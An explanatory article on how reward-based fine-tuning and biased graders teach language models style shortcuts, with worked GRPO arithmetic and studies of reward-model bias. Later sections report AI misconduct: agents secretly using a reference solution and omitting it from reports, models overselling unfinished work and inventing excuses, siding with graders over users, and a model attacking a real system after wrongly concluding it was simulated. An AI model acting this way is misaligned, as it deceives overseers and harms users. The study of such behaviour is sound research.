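# Style shortcuts and flexible reasoning in reward-based fine-tuning

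## How a grader's score changes a model

Reward-based fine-tuning comes late in a language model's training, after the model has learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers give the model prompts, have a grader score its answers, and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The grader can be a program, another neural network or a person. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, which in this case is an answer.

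A grader's score should depend on what makes an answer good for the task, such as correctness, relevance and reasoning that fits the case. But a confident tone, tidy headings or an unsupported claim to be right can also raise the score. Training may then teach the model those habits before it teaches careful work on the problem, or instead of it.

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had language models grade competition proofs from 0 to 7. For one problem from the 2022 Putnam, a North American undergraduate contest, OpenAI's o3 wrote a proof that relied on an inequality that fails when certain numbers exceed 1 in absolute value. A grader with a reference solution and a marking scheme caught the error and gave 1 point. A grader without them called the proof "essentially correct" and gave 7. Ma and colleagues read the 20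 proofs on which the two set-ups disagreed most and found that 80% combined sophisticated presentation with a fundamental logical error.

Suppose a user pastes that proof into a chat and asks whether it is valid. One answer restates the argument in numbered steps, calls each step sound and firmly concludes that the proof holds, without testing the inequality. Another tries a few values and shows where the inequality fails. A grader that doesn't test the inequality either may well give both answers top marks. We can work out how those marks change the model with simple arithmetic.

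### One training step

A widely used version of the procedure, group relative policy optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek on a mathematical language model. The company used the method again to train the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

The algorithm takes a prompt and has the current policy write several answers, with enough randomness that they differ. The grader scores each one. From each score the algorithm subtracts the average of the group, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The result is the answer's advantage:

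$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $\mu$ is the average score of the $G$ answers in the group, and $s$ is the standard deviation of their scores. A positive advantage means the answer scored above the policy's average on that prompt, so a hard prompt does not give every answer a negative advantage.

The update then follows the policy gradient, which in its simplest form is

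$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\, o_{i,<t})\right]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $q$ for the prompt, and $o_{i,t}$ for the $t$-th token (a word or piece of a word) of answer $i$. The term $\pi_\theta(\dots)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to that token, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction to move the parameters to make the token more likely. The algorithm moves them in that direction in proportion to the advantage, and in the opposite direction when the advantage is negative. The full method adds a cap on how much one batch can change a token's probability, and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Both limit how far the policy moves but add no information about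 whether an answer was good.

The table shows the marks out of 10 that two graders give to four answers to the question about the faulty proof. One grader skips the inequality, and the other tests it.

| Answer | Score, inequality skipped | Advantage | Score, inequality tested | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, declares the proof valid | 9 | +0.90 | 1 | −0.90 |
| Polished, finds the broken inequality | 9 | +0.90 | 9 | +1.51 |
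| Terse, declares the proof valid | 5 | −0.30 | 1 | −0.90 |
| Rambling, suspects the inequality | 1 | −1.51 | 5 | +0.30 |

With the grader that skips the inequality, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 3.32. (This is the population standard deviation, as in *PearlVLA* (2026), a paper on robot control.) The polished wrong answer gets the same push up as the polished right one. The rambling answer, the only other one on the way to finding the error, gets the hardest push down. Adding up the advantages by feature gives a rough idea of what the model learns. With this grader, the total is +1.81 for polish and −0.60 for noticing the inequality. With the grader that tests the inequality, the total is +0.60 for polish and +1.81 for noticing it.

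*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that if every answer in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, no matter how many of the answers are wrong. When the scores do differ, the algorithm divides by their spread, which turns small differences in score into large differences in advantage. Four correct answers with scores of 9.1, 9.1, 9.0 and 9.0 receive advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the extra tenth of a point was for headings, the only thing the model learns from that group is to use headings.

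Such preferences can add up over many scored answers. In the main run of *DeepSeek-R1*, each step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and the run's 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million scored answers.

### What the update strengthens

In the basic method of *DeepSeekMath*, every token of an answer receives the same advantage. The sentence that tests the inequality gets +0.90, and so do the opening pleasantry and the bullet points. Training separates their effects only over many answers, as features that appear more often in high-scoring answers than in low-scoring ones become more common. If high scores are as reliably associated with tone as with checking, both increase, and tone, which is easier to produce, tends to increase sooner. *DeepSeekMath* also tests scoring each reasoning step separately. This narrows down where the credit goes, but a step's score still doesn't include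 the reason for it.

So the update strengthens whatever produced a high-scoring answer, regardless of why it scored well. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) argue that on questions about cause and effect, a model that mistakes correlation for causation but still reaches the right answer gets the same reward as one that reasons properly, so the reward reinforces the mistake. They call this "Reward Entrenchment". They support it with a formal argument and a simulation, but did not train a language model this way from end to end.

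A grader's criticism can be as unfounded as its praise. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to mark proofs, using a reward that depended on how close its mark came to an expert's. They saw that the model could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right mark but citing flaws that didn't exist.

The word "reward" can mislead, since it suggests something that the model receives and wants. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain situations, and that this does not in itself give the model a goal of getting reward. For example, if the object a model is rewarded for reaching is also the only red one, then selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Turner later limited the essay to policy-gradient methods, which include the procedure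 above. The essay leaves open what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model, which matters because such a model can reason about graders. Shao and colleagues taught their proof-writing model the marking criteria so that it could deliberately pursue a high mark.

### What each kind of grader has to go on

Of all graders, a program that checks answers uses the least information and is the hardest to influence through style. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the program compares a final answer with the known solution or runs code against test cases, while a separate format reward checks that the reasoning sits between the right tags. Neither tone nor the quality of the reasoning affects the correctness score, so a right answer reached through flawed logic or luck still gets full marks. For example, if the question is whether a proof is valid, a policy that always answers "no" gets full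 marks on every faulty proof. Proof assistants such as Lean are the exception because they check every step, provided that the argument is written in their formal language.

A reward model is a network that learns from pairs of answers in which a person or an AI preferred one to the other. The probability that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ is usually modeled as $\sigma(r(a) - r(b))$, where $r$ is the network's score and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The network takes in a whole text and returns a single number. Any feature that correlated with approval in the training pairs can raise that number. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists authoritative tone and formatting among the examples. Developers also choose which text the reward model receives. For its helpfulness score, DeepSeek supplied only the final summary, without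 the reasoning behind it. The company avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them too easy to exploit in large training runs.

An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt to score answers. It can write out its reasoning before giving a mark, so it could in principle test the inequality. Whether it does depends on its ability and the rest of the prompt. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, o3 without any aids missed the experts' marks by 1.68 points on average and scored answers 0.92 points too high overall. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, its average error fell to 0.96 points and its upward bias nearly disappeared. The same aids reduced the average error of GPT-4o, a weaker judge, by a similar amount, from 3.00 points to 2.20, but even with both aids it scored answers 1.8 points too high.

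A marking scheme is one kind of rubric, a written list of criteria, usually weighted, that the judge checks an answer against. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, from atomic ones, which break quality down into yes-or-no items. The choice of items matters because the two answers to the user's question get different scores on "identifies where the inequality fails" but the same score on "explains each step clearly".

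People can check anything given enough time and expertise, but checking is slow. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking about 1,300 university-level proofs. At that rate, marking the 512 answers in a single *DeepSeek-R1* training step would take nearly 400 hours. So people mostly supply the preferences, marks and rubrics that other graders depend on. A human rater who is rushed or doesn't know the mathematics is in much the same position as the unaided judge.

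### Shortcuts, proxies and reward hacking

A shortcut is a feature or strategy that earns reward in training without the substance the reward should track. For example, if a grader gives marks for a confident tone, confidently declaring a proof valid is a shortcut.

The term "shortcut" comes from work on image classification. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) used it to explain many known failures, in which networks had learned rules that worked on test images resembling the training images but failed on others. A classifier that recognised cows on grassland failed when the cows stood somewhere else. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from some hospitals but poorly on scans from new ones, because it had learned to identify the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and to rely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. In a toy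 experiment, the training images always had stars at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners, so nothing in them showed that shape was the intended rule. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved.

In reward-based fine-tuning, the grader's score replaces the label. The policy also generates its own training examples, so a shortcut that earns reward becomes more common in the next batch.

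The proxy reward is the score that training optimises. A gold reward is an independent measure of the same quality that is better than the proxy, but not necessarily perfect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found it too expensive to collect enough human labels to compare the two, so they used a large reward model as the gold standard and trained smaller proxy models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons. As they optimised policies against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same design with a newer, 70-billion-parameter gold model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the unanimous verdict of three strong judges from different companies. Because that panel uses the same rubric as the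 training grader, it can reveal where the grader misapplies the rubric, but not faults in the rubric itself.

Reward hacking has several definitions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal one, which covers whether hacking is possible. It calls a proxy hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite order. Suppose that three rooms of a house matter equally but the proxy counts only the attic. A robot that cleans just the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while a robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all possible policies that act with some randomness, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, so practically every useful grader is hackable by this definition.

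In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), reward hacking has occurred when the optimised policy ends up with a lower true reward than the policy it started from. This definition covers policies that get worse, but not a policy that raises its score by learning to add headings and assurances and otherwise answers as well as before. A broader definition covers both cases: reward hacking is raising the proxy reward while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls.

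We can't tell from the score alone what kind of behaviour earned it. A model that gives a confident verdict on the faulty proof may be doing so by reflex, in which case it will continue even when evidence in the prompt removes the reason to. Or it may be adapting its answers to get the grader's approval, in which case it would start really checking the proof as soon as the grader did.

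## Fixed habits and adaptive strategies in today's models

Suppose the user with the faulty proof adds to the prompt, "Don't reassure me, just test the inequality." An untested verdict now won't satisfy this user, however confident it is. If the model still gives one, it is acting from a fixed habit. A model flexibly pursuing a goal would change its answer, because its behaviour depends on what the evidence suggests will achieve that goal.

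The difference between a fixed habit and an adaptive strategy is clearer with sandboxes, the closed environments in which models run code during training. If every training sandbox had the same flaw and a single command exploited it, a model could learn to type that command at the start of every task. On a user's computer, the command would fail because it refers to a directory that doesn't exist there, but the model would keep typing it. A model that had learned to escape from sandboxes in general would read the error message, look for another weakness and try to exploit it.

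The test for a fixed habit is whether the behaviour is invariant, meaning that it stays the same when the relevant evidence changes. Two looser tests usually give the same result. The first is whether the model has to reason about whether to do something, or which version of it to do. The second is whether the behaviour takes several planned steps, since a reflex can be a single unplanned step. Invariance is easier to measure than either, because a researcher only has to change the evidence and compare the answers. A lack of written reasoning is weak evidence that the model didn't reason, since it can reason inside the computation that produces a single token.

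Written reasoning can also make a fixed response look flexible. *RL creates split personas* (2026), an essay on how reinforcement learning makes a model's character depend on context, describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real system during a cybersecurity test. The model noted that publishing a malicious package on the real internet would be wrong. It then decided that it was in a simulation because it didn't recognise the certificate authorities (organisations that vouch for a website's identity) that secured its connections, although they were genuine. The essay suggests that training may reward this conclusion even when the surroundings look real. If so, the model's attack was flexible, but its belief that nothing was real was closer to a reflex, despite the reasoning before it.

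### A possible origin for stylistic tics

Regular users of language models soon recognise their verbal habits, such as calling a small choice a "judgment call" or announcing that an answer is honest. One hypothesis is that these habits come from LLM judges that developers apply in the same way to many kinds of task. A program that checks code has different requirements for each task, so the model has to work out what this one needs. A judge of tone or candour may like the same phrases in a bug report, a book review and a tax question. There is then nothing to reason about, and training can produce the phrases as a fixed habit. (Part of the score must still depend on the rest of the answer, or models would write little else.)

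The hypothesis would also explain why complaints have so little effect. A developer may put a phrase in a rubric because they think users like it, but the judge only checks whether the phrase is there. Whether users like it never affects the score, so training doesn't connect the phrase with what the user in the conversation wants. Users of Claude Fable 5 have reported that the model can explain accurately why a habit annoys them and then do it again. These reports are anecdotal. The explanation is conjecture, because AI companies disclose little about the judges and rubrics they train with.

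OpenAI has published the cause of one verbal habit. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in unrelated answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175%, and that two-thirds of them came from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of responses. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* (2026), OpenAI compared training outputs with and without the creature words and found that one reward signal gave higher scores to outputs with the words, even when the answers were otherwise similar.

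OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. But its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. The habit persisted without the instructions to be playful that had given it a purpose, as we would expect of a reflex. However, it didn't spread quite as the hypothesis describes. The reward applied to one personality, but the habit also got into the example answers that OpenAI used to fine-tune later models. A habit can therefore appear in contexts where it was never rewarded.

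Anthropic looked for a link between tics and graders in the model's internal activity. The 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (a report on the models' abilities and risks) describes this work, which used another version of the model. The researchers studied coding tasks from training with a tool that translates internal activity into text. In some types of task, the model often represented internally that a grader would score its work, almost always without writing this. It was mostly a background assumption, but in some cases the model seemed to choose its actions to satisfy the grader.

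The researchers then compared the model's internal activity at the end of the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" with its activity after longer versions, one of which added that the assistant was exploiting an LLM judge. Each difference gave them a direction they could suppress while the model worked. With a direction suppressed, the model less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct or declared that it had followed instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, most sharply with the most specific of the three directions. The content of the solutions and the approach to the code changed little.

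So these habits depend in part on an internal representation of a grader, but that doesn't show that the model is flexibly pursuing approval. A model doing that would change tactics when it learned what the judge prefers, for example by being modest with a judge that dislikes self-praise. The experiment didn't test for this, because suppressing the representation gives the model no new information about the judge's preferences. The result could also come from a learned association. If the training data includes discussions of how these phrases please LLM judges, the model may associate the phrases with graders, and suppressing the grader representation would then make the phrases less likely.

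Anthropic also rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use. The habits became less common and the reward fell, but signs of grader awareness declined only modestly, so other features of the prompts must help trigger the habits. The habits could still be reflexes, because a reflex can need a trigger and still occur whether or not it is useful.

### Whether models adapt to their graders

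The same system card describes an episode that looks much more like pursuit. A coding agent was working in a repository whose version history contained a finished reference solution. In its reasoning, the model identified the task as graded, and it used the reference while presenting its choice as ordinary engineering. Its final report didn't mention the reference. The task didn't forbid looking, but the model had to find an opportunity specific to that repository, which repeating a stock phrase doesn't require.

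Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks this kind of adaptation is general. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug* (2026), an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he argues that models develop something like a concept of a grading authority and orient their behaviour around it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a study Schoen worked on, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers during one training run. They also point out that reward hacking doesn't require any such concept, since a model may simply have learned to add a marker that skips difficult tests.

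A model may work out what a grader wants in tasks that look like tests and still carry fixed habits into ordinary conversations, so we can't infer what the tics are from evidence that models can adapt to graders. People who think the everyday faults are reflexes can accept all of Schoen's evidence about graded tasks. The remaining dispute is about ordinary work, where experiences differ. Some regular users say the latest models almost never cheat on their coding tasks, while others see it fairly often.

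In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that AI models, mainly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. When he gave Opus 4.5 a small research project that involved reproducing a published paper, the model often skipped substantial parts without saying so. Its reports on unfinished work tended to contain long lists of what it had done, sometimes with check marks. Yet when he asked models whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not.

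Some of this behaviour looks like a reflex. It often survived instructions meant to prevent it, and a model that wanted to please Greenblatt would gain little from a claim that a single question could expose. Other details are harder to explain as a fixed habit. The models were most likely to skip the trickier parts, where it wasn't obvious whether they had done the work. If an AI reviewer pointed out a gap, they often made up excuses, such as a nonexistent time limit, and the excuses often worked. They were much more responsive to a hint from a human user. Greenblatt thinks the models do seek the appearance of success, but that much of the behaviour, perhaps most, comes from assorted motives and rules of thumb that did well in training rather than from one coherent aim.

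A mixture like this casts doubt on any sharp boundary between reflex and pursuit. As training becomes more varied, a reflex can depend on more features of the situation. "Make an excuse" might become "cite a deadline to an AI reviewer, but do the work if a person asks", and a large enough collection of such rules would be hard to tell from a strategy. The invariance test can still help if the new evidence is unlike anything in training, though the result will often be a matter of degree. Separate rules should start to fail on such evidence, while a model that pursues an end should find another way to reach it.

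Another objection is that supervision is the real difference between tests and everyday use. Models often train on long tasks that they carry out alone, whereas users tend to set shorter tasks and correct the model as it goes. Greenblatt often ran models autonomously on very difficult work, and expects fewer problems when someone works closely with the model on typical software tasks. Opus 4.6 tended to start cutting corners after some 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. Researchers could separate the effect of supervision from that of a visible grader by setting the same task twice, with the same length and supervision. The model would receive a score after each attempt in one version, and in the other would see the scoring criteria only as a description of what the user wants. This would help to show when the bad behaviour appears, but not whether it is a fixed habit or an adaptive strategy.

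*RL creates split personas* offers an explanation of why behaviour varies with context, without assuming that the model is trying to please a grader. When a training task rewards bad behaviour, it pushes the model towards that behaviour both in general and specifically in similar situations. Other tasks cancel much of the general push, but part of the specific one remains. For example, a model trained to answer with a single token whenever the prompt contains "banana" can learn to do so without believing that a grader likes short answers about bananas. So a model that behaves well in one setting and badly in another isn't necessarily trying to please a grader. A commenter who defends the grader-pleasing account agrees that it doesn't explain all bad behaviour, and that the effect always depends on the type of task.

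### Turner's argument about reward and goals

Turner argued before this dispute that reward doesn't in itself become the model's goal. *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the example of an AI rewarded for putting trash in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations that recognise trash and guide the AI to pick it up, or "chisels cognitive grooves" into the AI. It would strengthen thoughts about reward only if the AI was already acting on them. Turner sees no more reason to expect that early in training than to expect an AI trained in a blue room to put trash away for the sake of blue walls.

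Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce models that want high reward, since evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim for it. This example shows that selection can fail to produce the matching goal, but not that it fails to do so in language models.

Turner's argument also doesn't imply that the strengthened behaviour is rigid. The trash-collecting AI might search unfamiliar rooms and plan its route to get trash into bins. It would then be flexibly pursuing a clean room rather than reward. Turner distinguishes what a model pursues from what its trainers reward, whereas the invariance test is used to tell whether a model is pursuing a goal or acting out of habit.

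Turner also allows in the essay that models could come to seek reward. If training covers many kinds of task, all of them may strengthen thoughts about reward, while each strengthens its own particular skills only narrowly. *Physics of RL* (2026) explores when this might happen, using a mathematical toy model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking reasoning more likely to win out over behaviours that score well without any thought of reward. Enough diversity can make such reasoning dominant even if it is rare at the start. The toy model doesn't show how much diversity a real language model would need.

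### Three outcomes to keep apart

Reward-based fine-tuning can therefore leave a model with a style reflex, with flexible pursuit of the grader's approval, or with flexible work on the task. For the faulty proof, we can separate them by changing what the model believes about its grader:

| The model believes that the grader… | Style reflex | Pursuit of approval | Work on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
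| likes confidence and skips the inequality | Confidently declares the proof valid | Confidently declares the proof valid | Tests the inequality and reports the error |
| tests the inequality | Confidently declares the proof valid | Tests the inequality and reports the error | Tests the inequality and reports the error |
| prefers hesitant answers and skips the inequality | Confidently declares the proof valid | Hesitantly accepts the proof | Tests the inequality and reports the error |

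These are pure cases, and a single answer can mix them. In Anthropic's experiment, the model advertised its own conduct less often while its code stayed much the same, so the advertising habit was at least partly separate from the coding. The model could have written the code to solve the problem or to satisfy the grader. When a grader checks the work thoroughly, both aims lead to the same answer, as in the middle row of the table.

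## What graders reward besides substance

A score can be wrong in several ways, and some do far more damage in training than others. It helps to split the score that a grader gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$ into three terms:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b(x,y) + \varepsilon$$

The first term, $q$, is the mark the answer deserves. The second, $b$, is the grader's bias, the points it reliably adds or subtracts for features that don't make this answer better or worse. The third, $\varepsilon$, is noise, which averages to zero. A tired rater who misreads a line contributes noise, and so does an LLM judge whose mark changes from run to run.

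Training compares answers to the same prompt, so only the differences between them matter:

$$r_1 - r_2 = (q_1 - q_2) + (b_1 - b_2) + (\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2)$$

If a grader gives confident answers an extra half point, that bonus remains when scores are compared, whereas two extra points for every answer would cancel and do no harm. Noise in the scores also remains, but it averages out over many answers. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, four times the bonus. The bonus would be undetectable in a single pair of answers. But suppose half of the 512 answers in one training step of *DeepSeek-R1* are confident, and the two halves are equally good. The standard error of the difference between their average scores is then about 0.18 points, so the half-point bonus is easy to detect. Over the run's 5.3 million answers, the standard error falls to about 0.002.

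A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, but the people who labelled its training pairs made random mistakes. When a type of pair is rare, the model can learn an accidental pattern from these mistakes. It then applies the pattern to every answer it scores, so the random errors become a consistent bias.

### When style is part of quality

Some credit for style belongs in $q$, and a grader that ignored presentation altogether would be worse. Numbered steps help the user with the faulty proof find the step that fails, and a plain "no, this inequality is false" is more useful than three paragraphs of hints. In the worked example, the grader that tests the inequality gave 9 to the polished answer that found the error and 5 to the rambling one that only suspected it. Part of that gap rewards the clearer writing, which most readers would consider fair.

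Graders make a mistake when they reward style in answers that lack substance. A firm verdict deserves credit only if the model has checked the proof. So we can't call a feature good or bad in every case. The sum above is only a rough model, because the value of confidence depends on whether the answer is right.

Bias towards style is hard to measure because style can also make an answer better. If a researcher changes only the style of an answer and the score changes, the reason may be that the new version really is easier to read. Comparing a tidy wrong answer with a messy correct one gives better evidence, because tidy formatting doesn't make a wrong sum better than a right one.

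### Where the bias comes from

Graders reward style partly because they have little time. A rater with five minutes for a proof can see that it is well organised and sounds confident, but can't check whether it is correct, so they tend to judge it by features that usually accompany good work.

Those features then enter the preference data. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared the winning and losing answers in several public datasets. In about 50,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, the winners averaged 192 words and the losers 160. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4 was the judge, the averages were 325 and 239. The longer answers may often have deserved to win, but a reward model trained on such pairs learns only which answer won, and word count is much easier to extract from a text than completeness.

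Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which LLM judges favoured text they had generated themselves. This bias matters when a developer uses one model both to write the example answers and to grade the policy, because the policy can then score higher by sounding like the judge.

Rubrics have a different weakness, which is that general items are easier to write than specific ones. An author can list "explains each step" and "states a clear conclusion" for any proof without reading it, but has to find the error before writing "notices that the inequality fails for values above 1." A developer who needs rubrics for thousands of prompts will be tempted to fill them with general items, and a confident answer that checks nothing can satisfy most of those.

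Criteria can still help if they direct the judge to content. In the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 scored answers separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The winning answers were only 13% longer than the losing ones, compared with 36% in AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 gave one overall verdict. The two datasets contain different answers, so the comparison is loose.

### Format bias in 2024

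To isolate the effect of formatting, Zhang and colleagues paired answers that contained a given feature with copies that had only that feature removed. They made 200 pairs for each of six features and counted how often a grader chose the original. GPT-4 Turbo chose it 89.5% of the time for bold text, 76% for lists, 87% for emojis and 89% for an affirmative opening such as "Sure, happy to help".

Open-source graders were less consistent in the styles they favored. One reward model, FsfairX, chose bold text 95.5% of the time but emojis only 15%. Other researchers had retrained a version of it to remove several known biases. That version chose bold text less often (77.5%) but lists more often (84%, up from 68.5%). ArmoRM, which scores several aspects of an answer separately, showed almost no preference about lists but chose bold text 98% of the time.

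Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased result, which assumes that formatting never helps a reader, but lists and bold text sometimes do. Still, bold text is unlikely to improve 98% of answers, and the Chatbot Arena votes showed no human preference for emojis comparable to GPT-4's. The paper also gives examples in which bold text led GPT-4 to choose the answer with worse content.

Their other experiment measured how little biased data it takes to shift a reward model. They removed every example with bold text or lists from a filtered version of UltraFeedback, then added a few pairs in which a formatted answer was preferred to the same answer without formatting.

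| Training data | Chooses bold text | Chooses lists |
|---|---|---|
| No formatted examples | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| With 0.14% biased pairs | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| With 0.35% biased pairs | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| With 0.70% biased pairs | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Each column comes from separate reward models, trained on pairs biased towards that feature alone. The unfiltered set had 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. The effect is probably so large because the two answers in each added pair differ only in format, so format is all the network can learn from them, and the rest of the data contains no counterexamples. Ordinary preference data would usually contain some, so the effect might be smaller there. Policies trained against these reward models used more of the formatting.

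### Five reward models in 2026

Developers have known about length bias for years, and several now choose their training data to counteract it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined how much bias remains in five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older OpenAssistant model built on the DeBERTa network. Skywork-Llama-8B topped the leaderboard for RewardBench 2, a test of how often a reward model ranks the better answer first. Most of the experiments used questions with known answers, from school arithmetic to graduate-level subjects, so that the researchers could set style against correctness.

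The length test used pairs of right and wrong answers of similar length (171 and 184 words on average), taken from a language model's repeated attempts at arithmetic problems. The same model then padded the right answers to about 477 words. A reward model without length bias should choose the right answer equally often whether or not it is padded.

To test for overconfidence, they compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". Ideally, a reward model ranks a plain right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong one. To test for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), they added a wrong suggestion to the user's question. They counted only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion, so ignorance couldn't explain its agreement with the user. To test the effect of answer order, they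 moved the right option from first to last in the question's list of options.

| Reward model | Chooses right answer, concise | Chooses right answer, padded | Drop when right answer hedges | Sides with user's wrong answer | Gap between first and last option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% | 37.2 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% | 4.4 points |
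| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% | 7.5 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% | 18.2 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% | 24.3 points |

(The length and order columns are for arithmetic. The other two average over several datasets.)

Padding the right answer had opposite effects on the old and newer models. The old model did no better than chance until padding made the right answer longer, and then it did well. The four newer models penalise length, and they chose the right answer 7.5 to 25 points less often when it was padded. Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to training data that developers had curated to remove the old preference for length. The models should still prefer the right answer, even though a user might well dislike the padding too.

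The penalty for hedging matters most for the user with the faulty proof. On arithmetic questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged wrong answer more than 99% of the time. Across five models and four datasets, the plain wrong answer usually scored higher in 19 of the 20 combinations. A policy trained on such scores would get more reward by sounding certain whenever it might be wrong, since certainty raises the score of a wrong answer without lowering the score of a right one.

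The order of the options had almost no effect on scores in some subjects but a large effect in arithmetic. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models usually favoured the first. The user sets the order, but a policy could still learn from these scores to pick the first option.

The remaining bias concerns the styles of particular language models. For each of ten open models, Fein and colleagues computed how much probability the model assigned to an answer, compared with the other nine. An answer with an unusually high probability under Qwen, for example, is written in something like Qwen's style. They correlated this measure with the reward for 4,800 answers to real user prompts. The average correlation was weak, around 0.1 in absolute size, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some styles. A correlation of that size would account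 for 4% to 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranks answers.

That evidence is less direct than the rest because it doesn't control for quality. If answers in one model's style are also better, even a perfect grader's rewards would correlate with style. The result does show that rewards vary with recognisable styles, so a policy could gain or lose reward by imitating one.

Fein and colleagues didn't repeat the tests of bold text and lists, so we can't tell from their results whether newer reward models still have those preferences. A model can also rank high on the leaderboard and still have considerable bias. Skywork-Llama-8B ranked first but had the second-largest penalty for hedging.

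### Simple and entangled biases

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases without retraining the reward models. A reward model turns a text into a long list of numbers, its internal activations, and computes the score from the activations in its last layer. The researchers averaged these activations over padded answers and subtracted the average over concise ones. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$ that stands for padding. For any new answer with activations $h$, they removed the part that lies along this direction and computed the score from what was left:

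$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the whole component, and a smaller value leaves some of it. The same method gives directions for hedging, position and agreement with the user.

The correction worked well for length. AllenAI-Llama-8B now chose the padded right answer 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%, and its results with concise answers hardly changed. DeBERTa fell to about 46% with either kind of answer, which is below chance and suggests that its earlier success with padded answers had little to do with arithmetic. For hedging, the average drop of 22.6 points almost disappeared. The correction for position clearly improved only some of the models.

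The correction also weakened a preference that reward models should have, for a plain answer over a hedged one when the answer is right. On arithmetic, Skywork-Llama-8B went from choosing the plain version of a right answer every time to choosing it 60% of the time. In a related test, the researchers labelled each answer with low, medium or high confidence and checked whether the level that the reward model favoured matched its accuracy. The full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. At half strength, Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation stayed at 0.35.

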